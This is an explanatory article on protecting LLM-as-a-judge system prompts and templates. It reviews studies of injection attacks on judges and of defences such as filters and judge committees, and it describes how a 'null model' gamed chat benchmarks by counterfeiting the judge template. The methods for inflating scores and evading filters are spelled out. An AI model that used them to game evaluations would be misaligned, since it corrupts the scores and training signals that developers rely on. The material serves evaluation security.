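# Evaluation-pipeline security: protecting system prompts and evaluation templates from manipulation

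## How an automated evaluation works and where its instructions can be altered

An automated evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of some other source of text, in which software marks the answers. A few lines of ordinary code can mark multiple-choice questions. Essays, summaries and chat replies are harder to mark because a good answer can take many forms, so evaluators now commonly use a second language model. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and the marking model the judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the method's appeal to the weaknesses of two older ones: expert reviewers are costly and hard to scale, and automatic metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text often miss the finer points of quality.

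Automated evaluation scores inform model comparisons, release decisions and training. Public benchmarks such as MT-Bench and Arena-Hard use judges to compare models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of ten governments and blocs, includes assessing how far a model could help with cyber misuse among the purposes of an evaluation. Developers weigh this kind of result before a release. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) concerns judges that score a model's outputs during further training on tasks with no checkable answer. A faulty rubric can therefore corrupt training labels as well as evaluation results. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices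 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 31, 2026.

### One request, from template to score

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) includes a judge template for GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems. The template is fixed text with three blanks, {question}, {reference} and {candidate}. The fixed text tells the judge to decide whether the final answer in the candidate response matches the reference answer, to overlook superficial differences of format, to fail any response that is unclear or incomplete, and to give a verdict of CORRECT or INCORRECT in set wording. The criteria in that text are the rubric. Between runs, templates like this one are stored in the evaluator's code repository, either as text files or as strings inside a program.

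Suppose the question asks how many rolls a baker needs to fill 12 trays with 8 rolls each. The answer in the key is 96. The model under test writes two lines of working and then 96. The pipeline copies the question into the first blank, the key's answer into the second and the model's text, the submission, into the third, character for character. It sends the completed template to the judge model as a single request. The judge generates a reply containing the verdict CORRECT. A parser, a short piece of ordinary code, extracts the verdict and ignores the rest of the reply. The pipeline stores a 1 for that question and, at the end of the set, averages the ones and zeros into the reported score.

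Gu and colleagues put the judge's part of this into a formula:

$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the item to evaluate, *C* is the context (usually the template), ⊕ is whatever operation joins them, and *E* is the evaluation that the model generates from the combination. The corresponding definition in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) allows *x* to be one sample, a pair for comparison or a longer list for ranking, and lets *C* include worked examples of good marking as well as instructions. A benchmark has many submissions, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, but usually only one *C*, so changing *C* changes the input to every judgment, while changing *x*₁ changes the input to only one.

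Real pipelines differ in where they put the instructions. Providers let developers divide a request into messages with different roles, chiefly a system message for standing instructions and a user message for the specific task. Gros and Gleave's simplest version puts everything in one user message, and another moves the marking instructions to the system message. The original MT-Bench code has only a generic line about being a helpful assistant in its system message and puts the criteria in the user message with the answer. Arena-Hard puts the criteria in the system message. So when researchers write about an attack on a judge's "system prompt", the text at risk is part of the evaluator's instructions but may not be in the system message.

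Parsers also differ in how they handle odd replies, and this affects scores. The MT-Bench parser takes the first bracketed number, so if the judge repeats a bracketed number from the submission before giving its own, the parser records the repeated one. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build business web applications, requires a structured reply with a score from its judge, lowers any score above the permitted maximum to that maximum, and skips the item if the reply cannot be parsed. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which uses a judge to mark answers about the security of mobile networks, allows up to three retries and then leaves the item out. Neither pipeline counts an unreadable reply as a zero. This is sensible when unreadable replies come from random glitches, but less so when an adversary can provoke them. A model that gets six questions out of ten right scores 60%, but if its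 four wrong answers all provoked unreadable replies, it would score 100% on the remaining six.

### One sequence of text

The blanks in the maths template do not keep the evaluator's instructions separate from the test-taker's text. The pipeline fills them before the judge starts work, and the judge, a language model, receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Only other tokens in that sequence mark where the evaluator's text stops and the test-taker's begins. The blanks look like the placeholders in a parameterised database query, but they lack the same protection. In a parameterised query, the developer supplies the command and the values separately, and the database engine can never run a value as a command. David C says this resemblance misleads people in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for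 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a model's input so that the model obeys it as an instruction. David C's example is an evaluation in which a recruiter has a model score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In the maths case, the submission would have a sentence about what the verdict should be where the working belongs.

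Model developers have responded with an instruction hierarchy, a rule about whose text takes precedence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how system instructions, user messages, tool output and the model's own earlier reasoning all arrive in one stream, with tags that label each stretch of text with a role. The role is supposed to determine how much authority the text has. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output, such as a fetched web page, as information rather than as instructions.

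The instruction hierarchy in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, has more levels. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system-level rules and messages, then messages from the developer who is building on the model, then those from users, then default guidelines that almost anything can override. A judge's builder would usually call their instructions the system prompt, but here they count as a developer message. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them some. In one worked example, the model acts much like a small judge. A developer asks it whether a blog comment is spam, and the comment advertises a digital coin and includes a remark to language models vouching for itself. The right response is still to call it spam. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put such material in specially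 marked blocks or a structured format like JSON, because it may otherwise be "extremely difficult" for the model to distinguish from the developer's instructions. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Researchers disagree about how well formatting and training can separate instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further. It proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into points in the same mathematical space, provided the architecture doesn't enforce a separation between control and data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov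 and colleagues (2025) try to build in some separation by rotating the numerical representation of every data token, so that the model receives a word in a submission differently from the same word in an instruction. This may be the right direction, but it requires changing the model, and evaluators mostly rent their judge models. Gros and Gleave observe that message roles and careful wording are the main tools developers currently have.

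David C would rather limit the damage than count on prevention, and he passes on a simple rule: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. This is good advice for an assistant that reads strangers' emails, but it suits a judge poorly, because a judge has to set marks and the student whose work it reads has no power over them.

All of these measures protect the template *C* from the submission *x*, but not from someone who can edit *C*. The hierarchy ranks text by its place in the request, and the model cannot check who wrote it. The model therefore treats an altered template as having the developer's full authority, and a judge that follows the hierarchy more faithfully will also apply the altered criteria more faithfully.

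### Three kinds of access

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) divides attacks on judges into two types. In a content-author attack, someone submits manipulative text and the pipeline passes it on unchanged. In a system-prompt attack, the attacker targets the judge's instructions. The paper's definition of the second type gives the attacker "access to the template instructions", which could mean the ability to read them or to change them. These abilities are very different, so it is better to distinguish three kinds of access: control of a submission, read access to the template, and write access to the template.

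Everyone who takes the test controls a submission, including students, job applicants, companies that enter models in a benchmark, and AI agents under test, which produce their submissions themselves. They can affect only their own verdicts, but there may be many of these. If a benchmark puts 500 questions to each of 20 models, it produces 10,000 verdicts. One manipulative answer affects one verdict, but a model that gave the same manipulative answer to every question could affect 500, which make up its whole score but no other model's. Head-to-head comparisons are a partial exception, since an undeserved win for one side also gives the other an undeserved loss.

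Anyone who reads the template learns the exact criteria and the exact wording the parser looks for. Reading it doesn't change a verdict by itself, but the reader can then set up a copy of the judge and test submissions on it privately until one works. Many templates are already public. The MT-Bench and Arena-Hard templates are in open code repositories, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* prints its judge templates in an appendix, including the rules it added against prompt injection. The evaluator's employees and contractors can still read private templates, and an agent under test may be able to as well if the grading files are on the machine where it works.

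The engineers who maintain the pipeline normally have write access to its instructions, but others can change them too, perhaps without the engineers realising. NAAIMES points evaluators to software packages such as Inspect and Moonshot, which come with many benchmarks installed, and an evaluator who uses one may be running a template that outsiders wrote and can update. The company that provides the judge model may also add instructions. OpenAI states that it may insert system messages into a request, above anything the developer has written, and that developers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. An agent under test could also alter the instructions if it has permission to change files on the machine that grades it.

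In the imaginary benchmark, an edit to the shared template before the run affects all 10,000 verdicts, and every later verdict until somebody notices. A careless correction to the wording can affect as many verdicts as deliberate sabotage. *SaaSBench* and *AutoSec-RAN* both have a separate rubric for each item, so a change to one rubric, or to one entry in the answer key, affects only a single question for all 20 models. Someone who could rewrite the parser or the stored scores could change as many results as someone editing the template, without touching the judge.

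### Secrecy and integrity

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means that the wrong people cannot read something, from integrity, which means that they cannot change it unnoticed. NAAIMES asks for both, but for different parts of an evaluation. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces contamination, in which a model trained on a test's contents scores higher than it would on unseen material. Scoring criteria, rubrics and graders have to stay the same from one model to the next, so that a difference in scores reflects the outputs and not the marking.

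A template can be secret or unaltered without being both. Everyone can read the Arena-Hard template, and a given run may still have used it exactly as published. A company can keep its template secret and still have one of its own engineers change it. Secrecy may make that change harder to catch, because nobody outside the company has a copy to compare. Publishing a template, however, gives test-takers material to rehearse with, so an evaluator can reasonably choose to publish it or keep it secret. In either case, the evaluator would almost certainly want to know which template had run.

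NAAIMES allows that evaluators may need to refine a rubric for open-ended questions after seeing early outputs, and asks them to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected results. A template can therefore change and still be intact, as long as it matches a version somebody approved and recorded. NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. This would expose a badly distorted rubric, but only if the distortion were present at the time of the check. If someone edits the template afterward, the evaluator still has a good agreement figure on file, but for a judge that is no longer in use.

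## The 2025 experiment comparing system-prompt and content attacks

In April 2025, Maloyan and Namiot published the experiment behind their division of attacks into two types. They tried the same four manipulations through the submission and through the judge's instructions, and the manipulations worked more often through the instructions. Their advice to protect system prompts and evaluation templates rests on this result. Al Masoud and colleagues tabulate nine studies of attacks that target judges or use them, and by their descriptions, only this one compares the two routes.

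### Five judges, four tasks and four attacks

Three of the five judges were models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were commercial models. The four tasks were predicting which answers people had preferred, assessing responses to search queries, comparing models on MT-Bench, and reviewing code. Maloyan and Namiot drew 50 items from each task, recorded each judge's normal evaluation, added an attack and ran the judge again. This gave 1,000 trials of each attack (five judges × four tasks × 50 items).

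Some of the attacks came from "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", a contest on the data-science competition site Kaggle. Entrants wrote short essays for several judges to score, and an essay did well if the judges disagreed about it. The winning entry opened with a string of long, rare words, apparently to disrupt the judges' processing, and then included a direct command about the score. Nearly all the effective entries contained such a command, and some presented it as a message from an authority.

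The simplest of the four attacks, basic injection, is a command to drop the task and award a particular score. Complex word bombardment puts the contest winner's rare words before the command. Contextual misdirection starts with text that suits the task, switches to something resembling an official notice, and then gives the command. Adaptive search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 50 candidate texts, tries them on the judge, recombines the ones that move the score furthest, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. Maloyan (2026) reports a budget of 1,000 model calls per attack in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. A test-taker will rarely get 1,000 tries at the evaluator's own judge, so this attack usually needs a private copy of the judge and its template.

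Maloyan and Namiot counted an attack as successful if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a head-to-head comparison. The change did not have to favour the attacker, so an attack also counted as successful if the judge detected the manipulation and deducted two points for it. They also reported changed verdicts separately, and those rates are much lower. Adaptive search succeeded in 73.8% of trials on the smaller Gemma, the highest rate in the experiment, but its rate of changed verdicts was only 35.6%.

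The commercial judges were more resistant but still vulnerable. Adaptive search succeeded in 45.7% of trials on GPT-4 and 42.9% on Claude 3 Opus, while the bare command succeeded in 32.4% and 29.8%, respectively. Adding the contest winner's rare words made the command less effective on all five judges. Those words may be better at causing disagreement, which the contest rewarded, than at raising a mark. The bare command also succeeded more often on the human-preference task (63.4% of trials) than on code review (38.9%).

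### A gap of about 14 points

The comparison of the two routes averages over all five judges and all four tasks.

| Attack | Through the submission | Through the judge's instructions | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic injection | 42.3% | 58.7% | 16.4 |
| Complex word bombardment | 35.7% | 47.2% | 11.5 |
| Contextual misdirection | 48.6% | 62.4% | 13.8 |
| Adaptive search | 53.2% | 68.5% | 15.3 |

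The four gaps average a little over 14 points, and the attacks worked about 1.3 times as often from inside the instructions. Maloyan and Namiot describe the difference as 15–17 points, but only two of the four gaps fall in that range. They also write that the gap was widest for contextual misdirection and adaptive search, although in their own figures it was widest for basic injection. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues gives an average of 15 points, which is slightly high. That figure restates the 2025 result and is not a second measurement.

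### Statistical checks

The 95% confidence intervals printed beside the success rates are the wrong size. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent trials, the usual approximation is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Basic injection succeeded in 57.5% of 200 trials on the larger Gemma, for which the formula gives a margin of 6.9 points. Maloyan and Namiot report 4.2 points. In his thesis, Maloyan repeats the 57.5% with a margin of 6.9 and widens the other margins in that table to match the formula.

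The original margins also vary with the success rate but not with the number of trials. In three different tables, a success rate of 42 or 43% has a margin of 3.6 or 3.7 points, whether it is based on 200, 250 or 1,000 trials. Going from 200 trials to 1,000 should cut the margin by more than half. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the bootstrap, the method Maloyan and Namiot say they used, which redraws many samples from the observed results to see how much the rate varies.

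The averages contain a second discrepancy. Every judge did every task the same number of times, so an attack's average over the five judges should equal its average over the four tasks. For basic injection, the two averages are 49.3% and 51.5%. For the other attacks, they differ by 1.4 to 1.9 points, far more than rounding could produce.

For every attack, the success rate averaged over judges falls between the rates for the two routes. Basic injection, for instance, averages 49.3%, compared with 42.3% through submissions and 58.7% through instructions. This suggests that the table of results for each judge mixes the two routes, though Maloyan and Namiot never say so, and the 200 trials they report per judge are too few for a full set of both. If the table does mix them, the much-quoted 73.8% combines the success rate of a dishonest test-taker with that of an intruder in the pipeline.

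Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Each rate comes from 1,000 trials, so the smallest gap, 11.5 points, has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The trials are not fully independent, since all five judges saw the same 200 items. But even if each rate were based on only 200 independent trials, the margin would be 9.6 points, still smaller than the gap. If something other than the attack route produced the gap, it was probably a difference in how the two conditions were set up.

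Maloyan and Namiot do not say whether the attack text in the system prompt came before the rubric, came after it, or replaced part of it, or whether the submission in those trials was clean. Text at the end of the instructions might well affect a judge differently from the same text at the start. They write that they have released their code, so running it could perhaps settle the question. They also state that the gap held for both downloadable and commercial judges, but give no separate figures for the two groups.

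The experiment also lacks a control condition. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to the system prompt would probably have moved some scores by two points anyway, but nobody tested this. Al Masoud and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which the choice of prompt template alone shifted judges' robustness to attack by up to 40 points. Judges are also a little inconsistent when nothing changes. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), identical inputs sometimes received different judgments even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Because the 2025 definition counts score changes in either direction, this ordinary variation would count as success, and editing the instructions may cause more of it than editing the submission.

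Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) did use controls in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, published a month after the April experiment. They attacked two other judges, each with 3 billion parameters, on MT-Bench comparisons. They attacked only through the submission and counted a success only when the verdict switched to the answer carrying the attack. Random text switched 1.2% of verdicts on one judge and 1.5% on the other, while simple instructions to choose the answer switched about 5%. In the April experiment, basic injection had succeeded in 42.5% of MT-Bench trials, averaged over five judges that included GPT-4. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different judges, wording and definitions of success. But the eightfold difference is a good reason not to quote either figure as the vulnerability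 of judges in general.

Success rates for stronger attacks also vary widely. Maloyan and colleagues succeeded just over 30% of the time with a suffix that a program optimised against the judge's probabilities. They also ran JudgeDeceiver, an optimised attack by Shi and others, which switched 22.8% and 24.1% of verdicts. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Shi and others had reported between 89% and 99%.

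Maloyan's thesis has less detail than the original on how the two routes compare. He writes in one sentence that attacks on the system prompt were considerably more effective than attacks through user content, and gives no figures. He also divides attacks into "instruction attacks" and "content attacks", which are easy to confuse with the 2025 threat models. In the thesis, a content attack is one that manipulates context, such as the rare words or the misdirection, regardless of who places it or where.

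The direction of the result is believable, as one would expect from the instruction hierarchy, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

### One edit and 10,000 submissions

Both success rates describe one item in one trial, but an attacker usually cares about the total number of verdicts changed, and altering the shared template once changes far more verdicts than altering one submission. In the earlier hypothetical benchmark, with 500 questions, 20 models and 10,000 submissions, the adaptive-search rates imply that one manipulated submission changes 0.53 verdicts on average. A model that put the attack in all 500 of its answers would change about 266 verdicts, and if all 20 models did so, they would change about 5,320. Adding the attack once to the shared template would change about 6,850. The template attack has 1.3 times the success rate, but each altered text changes nearly 13,000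 times as many verdicts.

The figure of 6,850 is an average over five judges, but a real benchmark often uses only one. If the same edit were used on that judge 10,000 times, the outcomes would tend to be correlated, so the edit might work almost every time or almost never. An attacker with a copy of the judge could find out which by testing the edit beforehand.

An attacker with write access also has no reason to stop at adding text. All four attacks compete with the evaluator's rubric, because they tell the judge to disregard instructions that are still in front of it. Someone who can rewrite the template can delete the rubric and put another in its place, and the judge then has one set of instructions and no conflict to resolve. Maloyan and Namiot did not test this. Evaluators rely on judges to follow ordinary templates nearly all the time, so a replacement would probably work far more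 often than 68.5%. If it told the judge to award ten out of ten whatever the answer, nearly all 10,000 submissions would get ten. (Under the experiment's definition some of these would still count as failures, since a submission that had honestly earned a nine or a ten would have moved by less than two points.)

So the system-prompt rates measure how often a judge follows an attacker's instructions when the original rubric is still in place. They are relevant to attackers who can insert text but not remove any, such as a contributor whose notes a script copies into the template. For an engineer with full access, or someone using an engineer's stolen password, the rates are best read as a lower bound.

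A single point of attack does help the defender in one way, because an evaluator can detect an altered template by comparing one text with the approved copy. Finding manipulated submissions requires examining 10,000 texts that all differ for legitimate reasons.

### Input filters

Maloyan and Namiot tested three filters that examine text before it reaches the judge. The first used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. It flagged text whose perplexity was unusually low or high, or varied sharply from one 50-token stretch to the next. The second searched for phrases typical of injected commands and removed or replaced them. The third was a small classifier the researchers trained on 10,000 hostile and harmless prompts.

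They reported evasion, the share of attacks that a filter failed to flag. The phrase filter missed 32.1% of basic injections and 63.7% of adaptive-search attacks. The classifier missed 39.8% and 67.5%, respectively. With all three filters in place, 18.5% of basic injections and 42.1% of adaptive-search attacks got through. Adaptive search had an advantage because its program favours candidates that seem unlikely to trip a perplexity check or a keyword search, the kinds of check used by two of the three filters.

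Maloyan's thesis reprints the adaptive-search figures from this test as attack success rates, but they are filter evasion rates, and an attack that evades a filter still has to work on the judge. Adaptive search succeeded in 58.6% of trials on average across the five judges. If evading the filters and persuading the judge were independent, an evasion rate of 42.1% would mean that about 25% of attacks succeed (0.421 × 0.586). This estimate is rough because the texts that evade a filter may be weaker or stronger than the rest.

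It does change the ranking of the defences, though. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that committees of judges clearly outperform filters, but they compare attack success rates for the committees with evasion rates for the filters. On the rough estimate, the three filters together do about as well against adaptive search as a committee of five judges, which let 26.8% of attacks through. Against basic injection, the filters let about 9% through, compared with 12.4% for a committee of seven. Filters are also much cheaper to run.

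Maloyan and Namiot do not report a false-alarm rate, the share of honest submissions that their filters flagged. Some of the filters' signals also occur in honest work. For example, the classifier takes account of code blocks and unusual formatting, and one of the four tasks was code review. Wrongly discarding 5% of honest answers would distort a benchmark's scores even if no one attacked it.

Some manipulations contain no phrases that a filter could flag. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added flattery, appeals to authority and other persuasive language to otherwise identical maths solutions. Judges then scored incorrect solutions higher, by up to 8% on average. Better detectors now exist for hostile prompts in general. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, carefully prompted general-purpose language models outperformed older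 classifiers and a commercial filter from Amazon. But such a detector is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, and its own prompt also needs protection.

### Committees of judges

The other defence replaces the single judge with a committee of several. Maloyan and Namiot's committees decided verdicts by vote and combined numerical scores by taking the median. The percentages below are attack success rates.

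| Committee | Basic injection | Complex word bombardment | Contextual misdirection | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models, same architecture | 38.5% | 32.7% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| 3 models, mixed | 29.3% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| 5 models, mixed | 18.7% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| 7 models, mixed | 12.4% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 19.3% |

In the thesis, Maloyan compares the seven-model committee's 19.3% with the 73.8% rate for the smaller Gemma alone, a fall of about 55 points. This baseline makes the improvement look large, because an evaluator with access to all these models would be unlikely to choose the weakest. Adaptive search succeeded against Claude 3 Opus alone in 42.9% of trials. A mixed committee of three reduced that rate only slightly, to 39.4%, while the committee of seven reduced it by almost 24 points but required about seven times the computation of a single model.

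It is not obvious why the committees worked as well as they did. The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority if its voters make independent errors and each is right more than half the time. Adaptive search fooled the judges 58.6% of the time on average, so they were right less than half the time. Seven independent judges with that failure rate would have a fooled majority in about 68% of trials. Maloyan accepts that the theorem does not cover his result. He hypothesizes that the committees worked because an attack tailored to one judge works only partly on the others. The transfer rates lend this some support: 58.3% of successful adaptive-search attacks carried over from one downloadable model to another, and 35.2% from a downloadable model to a commercial one.

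The voting rule may have contributed too. Maloyan and Namiot required at least 60% agreement for a decision. Four votes out of seven is only 57%, so a committee of seven needs five members to agree. If the judges were independent, five would give way to an attack in about 39% of trials, much less often than four would. An attack that split the committee four to three would produce no decision, and Maloyan and Namiot do not say whether they counted this as a failed attack. If they did, some of the protection consists of submissions left without a score, which can help a test-taker with a wrong answer, as an unreadable reply can. The Kaggle contest rewarded entrants for making judges disagree in this way.

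The committees' make-up is also unclear. An appendix gives settings for seven models, the five judges plus Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which would account for the largest committee. Only two of the seven, the Gemmas, belong to the same family. The committee of three with the "same architecture" must therefore have included a repeated model, included one not on the list, or been based on a looser definition of architecture. In 2025 Maloyan and Namiot called the advantage of mixed committees over uniform ones statistically significant. A year later Maloyan described the evidence on uniform committees as preliminary and said that measuring the effect would require a separate study.

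Later work on judges that nobody was attacking gives reasons for caution. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models tended to make the same mistakes on the same items. To express this as a number of independent votes, he used the formula

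$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. The sixth to ninth judges together added only 0.22 of a vote. On this test the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two related tests the best member beat the panel outright.

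These figures measure ordinary error, not susceptibility to attack, so they do not refute the 2025 committee results. But if judges share weaknesses to attack as much as they share mistakes, going from five members to seven should help very little, whereas Maloyan and Namiot report a fall from 26.8% to 19.3%. Committees also benefit because an attack on one judge does not always transfer to the others. An attacker who optimised one text against several judges at once would remove much of that benefit, but Maloyan and Namiot did not test such an attack.

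Evaluators can also require more than a simple majority of judges to accept an output. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, 14 judges checked feedback on faulty Python programs, and any four could veto an output as invalid. This rule reduced the largest error to 2.8% and handled missing votes better than majority voting did. It would make it harder to get a bad answer accepted, because an attacker would have to manipulate 11 judges rather than the eight needed for a majority. However, an attacker who wanted a competitor's good answer rejected would have to manipulate only four.

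All these schemes assume that the committee's judges receive unaltered instructions, and a vote gives little protection if they all apply the same altered rubric.

### The recommendations and the age of the judges

Maloyan and Namiot recommend comparing answers instead of scoring each one separately, using committees of five to seven varied models for high-stakes work, combining several defences, securing the evaluation pipeline, adjusting protection to the task, and watching for new attacks. The advice on filters and committees follows from their tests, with the reservations above.

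The first recommendation has weaker support from their own data. They say attacks changed comparative verdicts less often than they shifted absolute scores. But their definition of success includes every changed verdict, so the rate of changed verdicts could never have exceeded the success rate, however vulnerable comparisons were. Better evidence comes from an earlier study by Raina and others, which Al Masoud and colleagues report found absolute scoring much easier to inflate with a short universal phrase. JudgeDeceiver's results show that comparisons can also fail badly when an attacker optimises for them.

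Of Maloyan and Namiot's recommendations, securing the pipeline is the most relevant to system prompts and templates, and the least developed. They ask evaluators to pay particular attention to protecting both because system-prompt attacks had a higher success rate, but they do not say how. None of the defences they measured controls who can edit a template or detects edits to it.

The experiment's commercial judges, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a February 2024 version of Claude 3 Opus, were already old when it appeared. A developer choosing a judge in late 2026 would be unlikely to pick either. The thesis reuses the same five judges and the 2026 survey repeats the original numbers, so neither replicates the experiment on newer models. Gros and Gleave's test of mock tool calls gives success rates for 2026 judges, but only for attacks through the submission.

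The gap may well be wider on a newer judge, because better training in the instruction hierarchy should lower the figures for submission attacks but not for system-prompt attacks. A rerun could check this with fairly little effort if it stated where the attack text was placed, included a harmless edit as a control, and tested the most important case, a template that an intruder has completely replaced.

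## Published templates and the model that never answers

In 2024, anyone could test responses in advance on the judge used by three of the best-known chat-model benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. Their templates were public, and the judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4 that anyone could pay OpenAI to use. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used this access to find out how well a model could score without answering any questions.

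The "null model" is a few lines of code that return the same text for every question in a benchmark, with a different text for each benchmark. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions and measures how often the judge prefers the tested model's answer to one from GPT-4. Its main figure is a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard-Auto makes similar comparisons on 500 prompts, and MT-Bench scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10.

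| Entrant | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, hand-written reply | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Null model, optimised reply | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified real model, before October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |

Human graders would have given these replies no wins. The length correction added almost ten points to the best AlpacaEval result because the reply was short. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the null model led the best real model by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, but even a tie is surprising for a program that ignores the question.

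### A counterfeit template inside the submission

The constant reply won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons when it contained only self-praise or an instruction telling the judge to choose it. The successful replies imitated the template instead.

The null model's reply begins by imitating the headings, labels and punctuation that mark the end of its own answer. It then adds a fake copy of the template's next parts, with a new question that asks for nothing and two blank answers. The judge tends to treat this as the real comparison. Because the two answers are identical, the judge's bias toward the first answer decides the result, and the fake copy lists the attacker's label first.

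Evaluators often reverse the order of the answers to cancel out that habit, but this did not help here because the same text can win from either position. In the reversed order, the opponent's real answer comes after the counterfeit question, so the opponent seems to have disobeyed an instruction to write nothing.

Zheng and colleagues then improved the reply by random search. They put a string of tokens at the front, changed one token at a time, and kept a change if it did not increase the total

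$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log p_j(\text{null model wins})$$

where *p*ⱼ is the probability that the judge picks the null model on practice question *j*. The practice questions came from a public dataset, not from the benchmarks. The search needed only ten of them and 384 steps for AlpacaEval, and four questions and 64 steps for MT-Bench. At one call per question per step, the MT-Bench search would take 256 calls to the judge, about a quarter of the budget that Maloyan reports for one adaptive-search attack.

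Keeping the test questions private gave little protection. With Meta's Llama 3 8B as the judge, a reply optimised without them had a length-controlled win rate of 95.4% on AlpacaEval. Optimising on the actual test questions raised this only to 99.8%.

The choice of judge model mattered much more. Without the search, the counterfeit structure had a win rate of 2.9% with Llama 3 8B and 0.4% with the larger Llama 3 70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models were harder to mislead because they were worse at following instructions. After a separate search for each judge, the win rate exceeded 95% on both. But the optimised replies transferred poorly between judges. The one that won 86.5% of the time with GPT-4 won only 0.4% with GPT-3.5.

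Older attacks also failed in this setting. An adapted version of JudgeDeceiver won none of the comparisons. It had no access to the judge's internal gradients, which JudgeDeceiver normally uses, and no real answer to attach to.

### Hidden wording and hidden layout

One possible remedy is to publish a paraphrased template and keep the real one private. Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the AlpacaEval template four times, ran the search on the rewrites, and tested the resulting reply on the official template. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, it still won 92.1%, about three points less than when the search used the official template.

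So the attack worked without the exact wording, but it may well have depended on the layout. The rewrites changed the sentences but kept the section headings, field names, order of the parts and labels of the two answers, all of which the counterfeit structure imitates. Llama 3 8B was also an odd choice for this test, because the counterfeit structure had so little effect on that judge without the optimised tokens.

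The results suggest that layout matters more with GPT-4. Two simpler replies that copied less of the template's structure had win rates of 38.8% and 16.9% instead of 76.8%. An attacker who had to guess the layout might do about as badly.

Zheng and colleagues also tried three defences with GPT-4 as the judge, all against the hand-written reply. A perplexity filter, set just loosely enough to pass every ordinary GPT-4 answer, blocked nothing. A reminder in the template to prioritise the first instruction lowered the win rate from 76.8% to 62.5%. SmoothLLM, which randomly corrupts characters in the input, reduced the win rate to almost zero when it inserted or swapped 20% of the characters. But corrupting just 1.25% of the characters in honest answers from GPT-4o also reduced their win rate to almost zero.

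A much simpler check would catch the null model, since it gives the same answer 805 times. A real cheat would be less obvious, because it could add the manipulative text to genuine answers. When Zheng and colleagues did this with answers from GPT-3.5, the win rate started high and passed 90% as the search went on. The GPT-4 judge is now three years old, and Gros and Gleave have since tested pairwise judging on 2026 models, so the 2024 percentages are best treated as historical results.

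### The same attacks under different templates

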